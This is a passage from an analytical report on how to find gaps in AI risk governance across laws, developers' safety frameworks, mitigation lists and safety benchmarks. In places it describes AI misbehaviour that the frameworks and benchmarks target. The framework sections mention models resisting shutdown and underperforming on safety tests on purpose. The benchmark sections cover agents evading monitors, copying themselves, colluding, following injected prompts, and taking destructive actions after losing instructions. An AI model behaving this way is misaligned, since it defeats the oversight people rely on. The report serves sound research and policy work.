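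Scenarios also show how an agency is likely to use its discretion. Only the ICO could enforce the rules against the benefits chatbot, and AWO noted that the ICO takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. The grid would not show this, because the ICO's column would look the same for a government department as for a private employer.

In December 2025, the institute and AWO published a second analysis, this time of AI assistants that take on roles such as therapist, lawyer or companion. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes its four scenarios. A wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse. A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that aren't in the user's interest. A legal assistant gives wrong advice on a housing or benefits claim. A companion gradually moves a user toward intolerant political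 views. The researchers struggled to find an effective legal route to redress in any of the four.

In the wellbeing case, the medical device regulator's authority depends on a legal threshold. UK rules treat an assistant as a medical device only if it is meant for a medical purpose, so they probably don't cover a product marketed as "emotional support". A grid that listed this regulator under "mental health harm from AI" would be correct for some products but wrong for the ones in the scenario. Users would also find it difficult to prove a claim. Data protection law entitles them to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how the assistant behaved in their case. In many settings they must also prove that the developer fell below a standard of care, which is poorly defined for such new products.

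The method's main weakness is that its results depend on which scenarios are chosen. Smakman explains that the team chose realistic cases with vulnerable users or effects on society as a whole. This makes sense for finding serious problems but can't show what share of all AI harms the law handles badly. An analyst can reduce this problem by building the grid first, then writing scenarios for some cells that look strong as well as some that look weak. The answers also go out of date. AWO's 2023 ratings assumed Parliament would pass a pending data protection bill, which it never did.

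### Reviews by auditors, legislators and experts

Government auditors can test how well agencies carry out a particular function. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well agencies had assessed AI risks. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the nine agencies that lead on protecting critical infrastructure, such as water and energy, to assess AI risks in their sectors within 90 days and then every year. GAO took six activities from federal guidance and checked whether each of the 17 resulting assessments addressed them fully, partly or not at all.

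All 17 fully identified uses of AI in their sector, 15 fully documented their methods, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce risks. But only one addressed how likely any risks were. None measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Seven partly matched their safeguards to specific risks, and the other ten did not match them at all.

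A mandate grid would have listed all nine agencies as monitoring AI risks, and they did submit every assessment, but GAO's findings suggest the assessments were of little use for deciding which risks to deal with first. One cause was that the Department of Homeland Security did not ask for likelihood, or for a match between risks and safeguards, in the template it gave the agencies. Correcting that template could improve the work of all nine. GAO did not examine whether the agencies could make a water company or a power plant fix a problem. It also withheld the names of the sectors behind specific findings because the information could be sensitive, so readers can't tell which sector had the weakest assessment.

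GAO recommended that DHS quickly update its guidance. GAO reports that the recommendation was still open as of February 2026 and that DHS expected to finish in March 2027. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the agencies to report on AI every year. A 2021 law still requires them to assess risks to their sectors. A 2024 grid would therefore be wrong today, even though the same agencies still lead on the same sectors.

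The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has been examining whether regulators can protect people's rights from AI, and it questioned three of them in February 2026. Computer Weekly reports that the regulators warned that legal powers alone would not be enough, and that they need more funding and closer cooperation. Agencies have an interest in asking for money, but AWO, an outside organisation, had already reached a similar view of the ICO and the EHRC.

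In Australia, the policy organization Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI and public policy instead of analyzing each agency's powers. The experts judged whether current government measures were adequate against five threats from general-purpose AI. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86% of the ratings were "inadequate" for misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and 80% for AI agents that take unauthorized actions. Greg Sadler, the study's lead author, said nobody disputed that existing regulators should manage AI in medical devices and aviation, but that no regulator was in charge of these broader risks.

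The experts also estimated likelihood and severity, which most gap analyses leave out. They thought four of the five threats had at least a realistic probability of causing harm in Australia within five years. They rated the misuse of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as "severe," meaning 200 to 1,000 deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage.

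These ratings are a reasonable guide to which rows of a grid to examine first. But an expert may vote "inadequate" because no agency has the power to act, because an agency has the power but lacks staff, or because the expert doesn't know the relevant law. Only by reading the statutes can one tell these explanations apart. The ratings also depend on who took part, and several contributors work on AI safety or governance, including Alexander Saeri, who helped build the MIT catalog.

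### Two ways to misread a statute

An agency can have a broad power that applies to a risk without covering that risk in practice. According to the law firm Ashurst's *DRCF*, four UK regulators, including the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority, agree that existing legal frameworks apply to AI agents. This view and the second Ada Lovelace Institute study seem to conflict, but both can be right because data protection law can apply to an assistant even if its user can't get the evidence for a claim and the ICO is unlikely to investigate.

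A grid can also make rules look stronger than they are. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* reports that 58% of the existing standards it reviewed are non-binding guidance with no means of enforcement. Protection was weakest in identifying vulnerable people, directing them to regulated help and giving them a way to complain. A mark under "set rules" should record whether the rules are binding.

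For each power, the analyst should also ask what would prompt the agency to use it. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that these reports help prevent cases in which a model is dangerous but regulators have no meaningful knowledge of it. If the law's definition of a serious incident excludes a dangerous near miss, the AI Office may never learn that it should act, even if it has the power to.

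The opposite mistake is to treat a law as irrelevant because it doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence." Australia's consumer law is technology-neutral, so an analyst using a keyword search could miss it and record a gap. But a government review found the law broadly fit for AI products and services, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*. That finding is compatible with the Good Ancestors results because consumer law protects people who buy a product, while the experts were most worried about models that help criminals harm people who never bought anything.

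This distinction matters in practice in Australia. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the government has dropped its proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI and now relies on technology-neutral laws. That approach is reasonable for the harms those laws reach, but a favorable review of consumer law provides no evidence about harms outside their reach.

To avoid missing older laws, the analyst can search statutes for words that describe the harm, such as "injury," "defect" or "misleading." The analyst then checks whether the terms that trigger the agency's power fit an AI system. Smakman points out that the legal status of an assistant's "decisions" is a new question, so a power that depends on somebody having made a decision might not apply. The analyst should mark such a cell "uncertain" until a court or regulator settles the question.

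## Comparing developers' safety frameworks and the measures they propose

AI developers can often act on a risk before any agency can, because they decide which tests a model must pass and when to release it. An analyst comparing their published safety frameworks with a risk catalog has to separate the risks a company has promised to act on from those it only mentions.

### Tracked risks and named risks

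A framework *tracks* a risk if it gives both a threshold and a response. The threshold is a level of ability or behavior at which the company must act, and the response is what it promises to do. If either is missing, the framework only *names* the risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds. For cyberattacks, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software vulnerabilities. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

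The same framework lists five "research categories" that have no thresholds yet. One is a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and another is deliberate underperformance on safety tests. A coder who counted mentions would score these categories the same as cyberattacks.

The analyst should start by collecting every document in which a company makes safety commitments, noting the version and date of each. OpenAI has two main ones. It published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. A company may also deal with a risk outside its framework, as OpenAI does with persuasion.

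The next step is to copy each threshold and response next to the risk it concerns, then match the risks to the catalog with a *crosswalk*, a table that pairs the categories of one document with those of another. The match should be based on the threshold's text, since the heading may not match what the threshold covers. Meta's cybersecurity thresholds include a model that can run scams from start to finish, which the MIT catalog puts under fraud. OpenAI's 2026 framework has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but its two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and the framework does not track nuclear or radiological ones.

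Some thresholds are tentative. Google DeepMind calls its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" and its levels for models that might undermine human control "illustrative." These need their own code in the comparison because the company has specified what it would look for but hasn't settled on it.

### Which risks have thresholds

The table below applies these codes to eight developers and the four systemic risks in the EU Code of Practice. The OpenAI row uses OpenAI's May 2026 framework. The other rows use the versions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

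| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Tracked | Named | Tracked for AI research | – |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Tracked for biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked for self-improvement, otherwise exploratory | Named |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked for AI research, otherwise exploratory | Exploratory |
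| Meta | Tracked for biological and chemical | Tracked | – | – |
| Microsoft | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked for AI research | – |
| Amazon | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked for AI research | – |
| xAI | Tracked for biological and chemical | Named | Tracked with an honesty test | – |
| NVIDIA | Named | Named | – | Named |

Seven of the eight developers track at least some of the weapons risks, and five track cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation is the clearest gap in the table, because no developer has a settled threshold for it.

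The Code asks its signatories to define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's published framework has no such tiers for manipulation. The fuller framework it summarizes could contain them, but OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing before release. This is reasonable for campaigns that become visible only once many people use a model, but it leaves OpenAI without a published level at which it would hold a model back.

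The loss-of-control column depends on whether the crosswalk counts thresholds for models that could do or greatly speed up AI research, which five of the developers have. The Code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems as possible sources of loss of control, so it makes sense to count these thresholds. But a model could automate research and still do what its developers tell it. If the analyst counts only thresholds for evading human control, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon lose their entries, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have only exploratory ones.

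xAI's entry is also weak under the stricter reading. Its threshold requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and an honest model could still be hard to control for other reasons.

Comparing OpenAI's row with the Code is partly circular because OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework to meet the Code and adopted the Code's four categories, in places nearly word for word. It is therefore uninformative that OpenAI names all four risks. The missing thresholds are still informative, because OpenAI could have adopted the categories without setting thresholds for them.

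Most of these rows need rechecking before anyone uses them to describe current policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, is organized around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, so the analyst would have to code it from scratch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Meta's framework has since gained provisions on loss of control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical cyber threshold.

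The frameworks don't cover most of the risks in the full MIT catalog. METR lists the risks that 12 developers cover, including the eight in the table. A few of these risks fall outside the Code's four, such as unlawful discrimination (Cohere and NVIDIA) and child sexual exploitation (Cohere). None of the 12 lists includes environmental harm, job losses, the concentration of power or harms from interactions between AI agents.

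One reason is that most of these frameworks cover only severe harms. OpenAI's 2026 framework uses the example of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Job losses could cost far more than $1 billion without any single incident causing them. Companies may also handle a risk such as privacy through a separate program.

### What two published comparisons measure

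METR compared the 12 frameworks on nine elements and quoted the relevant passages from each.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
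| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Thresholds are less useful without the commitment in the last row, to draw out a model's full abilities. If a test underestimates what a model can do, the model can cross a threshold without anyone noticing, and the developer never starts the promised response. Magic and xAI have thresholds but, by METR's count, have not made this commitment.

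METR's separate list of covered risks mixes risks that developers track with risks they only name. It includes cyber operations for Anthropic, although version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that the threshold and the necessary safeguards were still unclear. It also lists four risks for NVIDIA, although the table of elements shows no capability thresholds for the company. An analyst who treated the list as a record of commitments would miss both gaps.

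The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assesses both whether companies have safety practices and how good those practices are. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Four indicators concern safety frameworks: how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them, and assigns responsibility. The institute took these four from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of frameworks, but had its own panel of seven experts do the grading.

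| Company | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

These grades are of little use for finding neglected risks, because a company could earn a high grade for managing two risks rigorously and a low one for covering ten vaguely. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received passing grades without having published a framework, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

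The reliability of the grades is also hard to judge. Each expert graded only some domains and could weight the indicators freely. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't calculate how much the experts agreed. A C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. And since the panel relies mostly on public documents, it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.

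The two comparisons seem to disagree about xAI. METR counts it among the nine developers with conditions for halting release, and quotes a rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Both could be right if xAI sets a limit without specifying who enforces it, or if the framework changed in the six months between the comparisons. If the institute is right, xAI's two "tracked" entries should be changed to "named."

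Making thresholds more measurable, as the institute advises, does not guarantee a good grade. xAI's limits are among the few with numbers, yet its framework gets a D. A number makes it easier to check whether a company has kept to its limit, but the limit can still be too lenient or measure the wrong thing.

Yes-or-no coding can also miss changes over time. METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By June 2026, according to the institute, all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. A new count could still mark a weakened framework as having halting conditions. An analyst who compares versions should therefore record the conditions attached to each promise.

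### Sorting the measures

Developers' frameworks contain only some of the measures that people have proposed. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and sorts the 831 into a *mitigation taxonomy* with 4 categories and 23 subcategories.

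The team began with measures from four documents and grouped similar ones into categories. It then classified measures from further documents, changed the categories to accommodate those that didn't fit, and repeated this three times. People extracted the measures because language models missed some, merged others and made some up. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, which people then checked.

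| Category | Measures | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), post-deployment monitoring (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |
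| Not classified | 16 | – |

The "testing and auditing" and "risk management" categories together make up 30% of the measures. Both are broad. Risk management, for example, ranges from assessing whether a developer's safety framework is adequate to checking suppliers before buying an AI system. Many of the measures in these categories help an organization find or assess a danger, but reducing it takes another measure.

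The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology's profile for generative AI (203 measures) and the British government's guide to frontier AI safety (170) together supply 45% of the total. The sample also includes a draft of the EU Code and California's vetoed SB 1047, so some measures in the database were proposed but may not be in use.

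The least common subcategories include protections against conflicts of interest (8 measures), staged deployment (8) and model alignment (9), which means making AI systems follow human values and intentions. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, July 2025 draft) highlights alignment because of its importance for catastrophic risks, but warns that a subcategory's frequency doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or use. Most of the documents advise organizations on managing AI, so they may include little about alignment research even if many researchers are working on it.

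### Crossing risks with measures

The team considered sorting the measures by the risk they address, but more of them fit a structure based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure is technical or social, so the taxonomy alone can't show which risks lack measures. To find those risks, the analyst needs a table with risks as rows and measures as columns, and should mark a cell only if a document connects that measure to that risk.

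Here is a small example from OpenAI's 2026 framework, with an extra row for measures that it doesn't connect to a particular risk.

| Risk | Risk tiers | Monitoring after release | Incident response plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | – | – |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | – | – | – |
| Harmful manipulation | – | Yes | – |
| Interactions between AI agents (not a listed risk) | – | – | – |
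| No particular risk | – | Yes | Yes |

The table separates three situations that a count of mentions or measures would mix up:

- **A risk that nobody names.** The framework doesn't list interactions between AI agents as a risk category. Someone first has to decide whether the risk belongs there. The row exists only because the analyst took it from an outside catalog.
- **A risk named without a measure.** The framework names nuclear and radiological weapons but attaches none of the three measures to them. OpenAI plans more research and talks with national security officials, and explains that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The missing work here is to develop a measure or find someone better placed to do so.
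- **A measure without a stated risk.** The incident response plan applies to many kinds of safety incident. It may help with every row, but the text doesn't say how well it would work for any of them.

The result can depend on how the analyst treats general measures, such as the incident response plan. If the analyst counts the plan for every risk, no row is empty, which hides the gaps. If the analyst leaves it out, biological weapons wrongly appear to have no emergency plan. Keeping general measures in their own row avoids both errors.

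Parts of such a table already exist. Saeri and colleagues report that seven of their 13 documents explicitly connect measures to risks. Two do so implicitly, for example by mentioning a danger in a measure's description, and four don't do so at all. The seven documents contain 539 of the 831 measures, or 65%. This is an upper limit on the share of measures explicitly linked to risks, because a document can connect some of its measures to risks but not others.

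The *Unified Control Framework*, one of the seven, lists checking an AI system's alignment as a control for the risk that AI pursues its own goals, which is also a subdomain in the MIT catalog. Another, by Gipiškis and colleagues, pairs sources of risk with measures to address them. Combining it with the MIT catalog would require mapping sources to harms, since one source, such as flawed training data, can lead to several of the harms in the catalog.

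Saeri and colleagues say a critical next step is to map measures to risks comprehensively. MIT's prototype AI Risk Navigator is a move in that direction.

Even a rough comparison can change how we explain a gap. None of the 12 frameworks in METR's list covers environmental harm, and only two federal documents cover it in substance. But five of the 13 mitigation documents propose 11 measures for it, such as assessing a system's carbon footprint and improving its energy efficiency. Since these documents already propose measures, a funder might do more by getting companies or agencies to adopt them than by paying for another list. The funder would first need evidence on how well the measures work and what they cost, which the taxonomy doesn't provide.

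## Finding risks that tests of AI models leave out

A company that sets a threshold for a dangerous ability needs a test to detect when a model crosses it. An analyst can find missing tests by matching each test in the evaluation portfolio to a row of a risk catalog, as with laws. Finding all the tests is difficult because developers and outside evaluators keep some private.

In an early example from 2024, Zeng and colleagues compared three benchmarks with the AIR 2024 catalog. Of the 45 categories they used, 21 appeared in at most one benchmark. The categories missing from all three included automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices and discrimination against protected groups.

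They then wrote 5,694 prompts to cover the whole catalog and tried them on 22 models. One prompt gives a fictional customer's credit score, income and debt ratio, and asks the model to decide whether to approve a $50,000 loan. Most models made such decisions without warning against using them for real applicants. This result is better evidence than an empty row because it shows that the missing tests would have found a problem.

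The gap for discrimination is less convincing because BBQ, a benchmark with 58,492 questions about social bias, had been public since 2022. It wasn't among the three benchmarks, which test how models respond to harmful requests. An analyst who treated those three as the whole field would have reported a gap that other researchers were already working on. Later audits with much larger collections of questions have the same problem.

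### Counting questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into the 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and 9 propensities (what it tends to do) in the EU Code of Practice. A question could count toward more than one category.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
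| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or failed coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Three of the 13 capabilities and two of the 9 propensities had no questions at all.

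The large counts need as much scrutiny as the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, because the audit counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out false statements, supplied only 738. The audit also counted 9,502 questions as testing whether a model can process images or sound, but most of them only describe something visual in words.

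Mapping the questions to the Code's four systemic risks inflates some of these numbers further. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of the questions concern harmful manipulation, but only by counting hallucination and bias as components of that risk. Only 0.3% of the questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Since none of the eight developers compared in the previous section has a settled threshold for manipulation, treating this risk as covered could hide a gap. The mapping assigns 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of them concern "misalignment," and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

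Prandi and colleagues compared the language model's labels with expert labels for 597 questions and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But there were only 31 cyberattack questions, and a sample that small would contain an average of about 0.1 of a question from that group, so it provides almost no evidence about the rare categories. The zeros are still believable for these six benchmarks, since exam questions can hardly test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

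The choice of benchmarks matters more than how the questions were classified. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 benchmarks that five major developers use, selected five of them, and added a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam. They excluded coding and mathematics tests because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety, although hacking and AI research both require coding. SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, is on the list of 23 but not among the final six. The count of 17 questions on CBRN weapons is therefore a poor measure of how much developers test for risks from these weapons.

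### Looking for the missing tests elsewhere

The obvious place to look for the missing tests is in agent benchmarks, which give a model tools and a task with several steps, then check what it does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 agent benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. Several of these benchmarks test abilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions.

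RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, has 86 tasks that test abilities a model would need to replicate itself, such as copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and setting itself up on new computers. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task while appearing harmless to a monitor. ColludeBench and Colosseum test for collusion between agents. The zeros for self-replication, evading oversight and collusion therefore reflect gaps in six question sets rather than a complete absence of tests. The gap for conflict and failed coordination partly extends beyond those sets, because Li and colleagues found no benchmark for failures that cascade from one agent to the next.

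The zero for AI research is harder to check. Li and colleagues excluded benchmarks that measure an agent's abilities but not its safety. A test of whether a model can do AI research measures ability, so it could fall outside both audits. Five of the eight developers in the previous section have thresholds for AI research, which is indirect evidence that such tests exist, since developers can't apply a threshold without some kind of test. But readers can't tell from a published threshold how good the test is.

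Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also use confidential evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that these support their point because they aren't part of a standardized system of public accountability. That is a fair response if the question is whether public benchmarks are enough to demonstrate compliance with EU law. But they also claim that the field lacks "any standardized method" to detect the three capabilities that no benchmark question covered, and a review of six benchmarks can't establish that. A funder who believed this claim might pay for a test of self-replication thinking it would be the first, when RepliBench already exists.

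### Counting benchmarks

Li and colleagues sorted their 40 benchmarks by the risks each mainly tests, and counted some under more than one risk. Counting whole benchmarks keeps a large question set like MMLU from dominating the results.

| Risk from AI agents | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Unreliable or inconsistent behavior (robustness) | 0 |
| Harm to or from the agent's surroundings | 3 |
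| Direct misuse | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Memory | 7 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 |

Robustness is the only empty row. Seven benchmarks touch on it, but none mainly tests whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords its instructions, or whether a small error grows over a long task. Prandi and colleagues counted more than 36,000 questions about unreliable performance, so this gap is specific to agents. An agent that misremembers a fact can act on the mistake, for example by sending money to the wrong account.

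Li and colleagues' category definitions partly explain the other rows with few benchmarks. "Surroundings" covers both physical harm and harm through software, such as malicious plug-ins, but all three of its benchmarks are about household robots. "Direct misuse" looks little tested because the review excludes the many tests that put harmful requests to chatbots without tools. "Misaligned goals" has only four benchmarks because the review counts deception and resistance to shutdown under loss of human control. One author assigned the categories and used language models to look for mistakes, which Li and colleagues say is no substitute for independent coding, so the difference between three benchmarks and five is not meaningful.

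A row with many benchmarks can still leave out a risk. Seven benchmarks are mainly about memory, and most of them test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's stored notes. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for its conversation history and the software replaces that history with a summary. The summary can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting." Li and colleagues report that this has already led agents to take destructive actions in real use.

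Developers can have a benchmark for a risk and still not know how well their models handle it. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. When Li and colleagues ran both, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed practically every injected instruction in AgentDojo and none of the 50 in InjecAgent. A developer that ran only InjecAgent could mark prompt injection as tested and conclude that its model was safe.

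Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, most of them not about agents. Instead of sorting them by risk, they asked how much researchers already knew about the failures each one tests for:

- **Known failures (170 benchmarks):** documented problems with fixed triggers, such as a set list of prompts that get models to break their rules.
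- **New versions of known failures (33):** for example, software that generates new prompts of this kind.
- **Overlooked failures (5):** problems that researchers understand in other areas of machine learning but seldom treat as safety issues, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
- **Unforeseen failures (2):** LLMArena, for example, revealed harmful behavior that emerged when agents interacted.

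The main result, that about four in five benchmarks test for known failures, is probably right, but the exact share is uncertain. Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, which is a good way to find every type of benchmark but not to estimate how common each type is. The count of five also depends on the search terms, which included "bias" and "adversarial" but not "robustness," so the search would have missed many tests of performance on unfamiliar data.

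It's also unsurprising that few benchmarks look for unforeseen failures, because their designers usually have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Open-ended testing by people who try to break a model is better suited to finding such failures, but a count of benchmarks leaves it out.

Benchmark scores also leave out how often a danger comes up in practice. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, which refused 80.6% of the prompts about sexual content in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism. In WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions, 5.93% involved sexual content and 0.79% violence or extremism. Multiplying each failure rate by the corresponding share gives:

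sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 5.93% ≈ 1.15% of all requests

violence and extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.79% ≈ 0.12% of all requests

The model's refusal rates for the two categories are similar, but users would get prohibited sexual content almost ten times as often as content in the other category. The paper's main table swaps the results for these categories, but its appendix lists them correctly. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, and it doesn't account for how serious each failure is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity.

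### Counting what developers report

A benchmark is of little use if developers don't run it or don't publish the results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outside evaluators. It scored reporting on seven impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with unclear methods, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret it.

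Developers' scores were low and fell over time. The table combines the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The score for environmental cost fell sharply. The bias score fell less, and in the third quarter of 2025 it rose to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, though that figure is based on only 11 models. A change in which companies release models could explain part of both trends, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

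Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 10 people from organizations that develop models. One said that bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. These explanations are plausible, but 10 interviews can't show how common they are.

Developers' reports average 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, but these averages don't show how many more impacts outside evaluators cover. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies separately for each impact, so a study of bias entered the sample because it tested bias. If they had scored a study of bias alone on all seven impacts, it could have averaged at most 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The 2.64 must therefore mostly leave out impacts that a study didn't address, while developers get a zero for every impact they omit. The developers'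 average thus depends on both how many impacts they report on and how much detail they give, while the outside average mainly measures detail. Outside evaluators probably do report on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance in more detail.

Outside evaluators can't fill in what developers leave out about some impacts, because prompting a model can't reveal what a company paid its moderators or how much electricity it used for training. Only 8% of the release reports mention the working conditions of data labelers and moderators, and outside evaluators reported almost nothing on them either.

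Bias looks heavily tested in Prandi and colleagues' count of questions but neglected in Reuel and colleagues' scores of reports. Both results can be right, because nearly all the bias questions come from BBQ, and few developers report using it. Of the five that Prandi and colleagues examined, only OpenAI and Anthropic did. Evidence that developers use the tests is missing, so writing more questions wouldn't help much.

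Reuel and colleagues excluded reports from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because those reports cover other risks, such as biological weapons. So we can't use their results to judge whether developers neglect tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Which gaps survive

The reported gaps differ in how well they hold up against tests from outside each audit, and in what evidence could still close them.

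| Reported gap | Does it survive? | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication, evading oversight, collusion | No, agent benchmarks test all three | Evidence that developers don't run these benchmarks |
| AI research | Probably only in public question sets | Published methods and results from developers' tests |
| Manipulation | Uncertain | A search for tests that measure changes in people's beliefs or actions |
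| Consistent safety of agents | Yes, among public benchmarks | Private tests that repeat tasks with reworded instructions |
| Safety instructions lost from an agent's memory | Yes, among public benchmarks | Private tests of long tasks, before and after summarizing |
| Environmental cost and moderators' working conditions | Yes, in developers' reports | Electricity and employment records |

The two agent gaps are the best candidates for new benchmarks, because a test could plausibly measure those risks and Li and colleagues searched for such a test. The last gap needs disclosure rather than a new benchmark.

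### Auditing a portfolio when some tests are private

Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep a test private. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. A detailed test about biological weapons could also help someone build such a weapon. The analyst therefore shouldn't insist on publication, but also shouldn't assume that private tests exist whenever public ones are missing.

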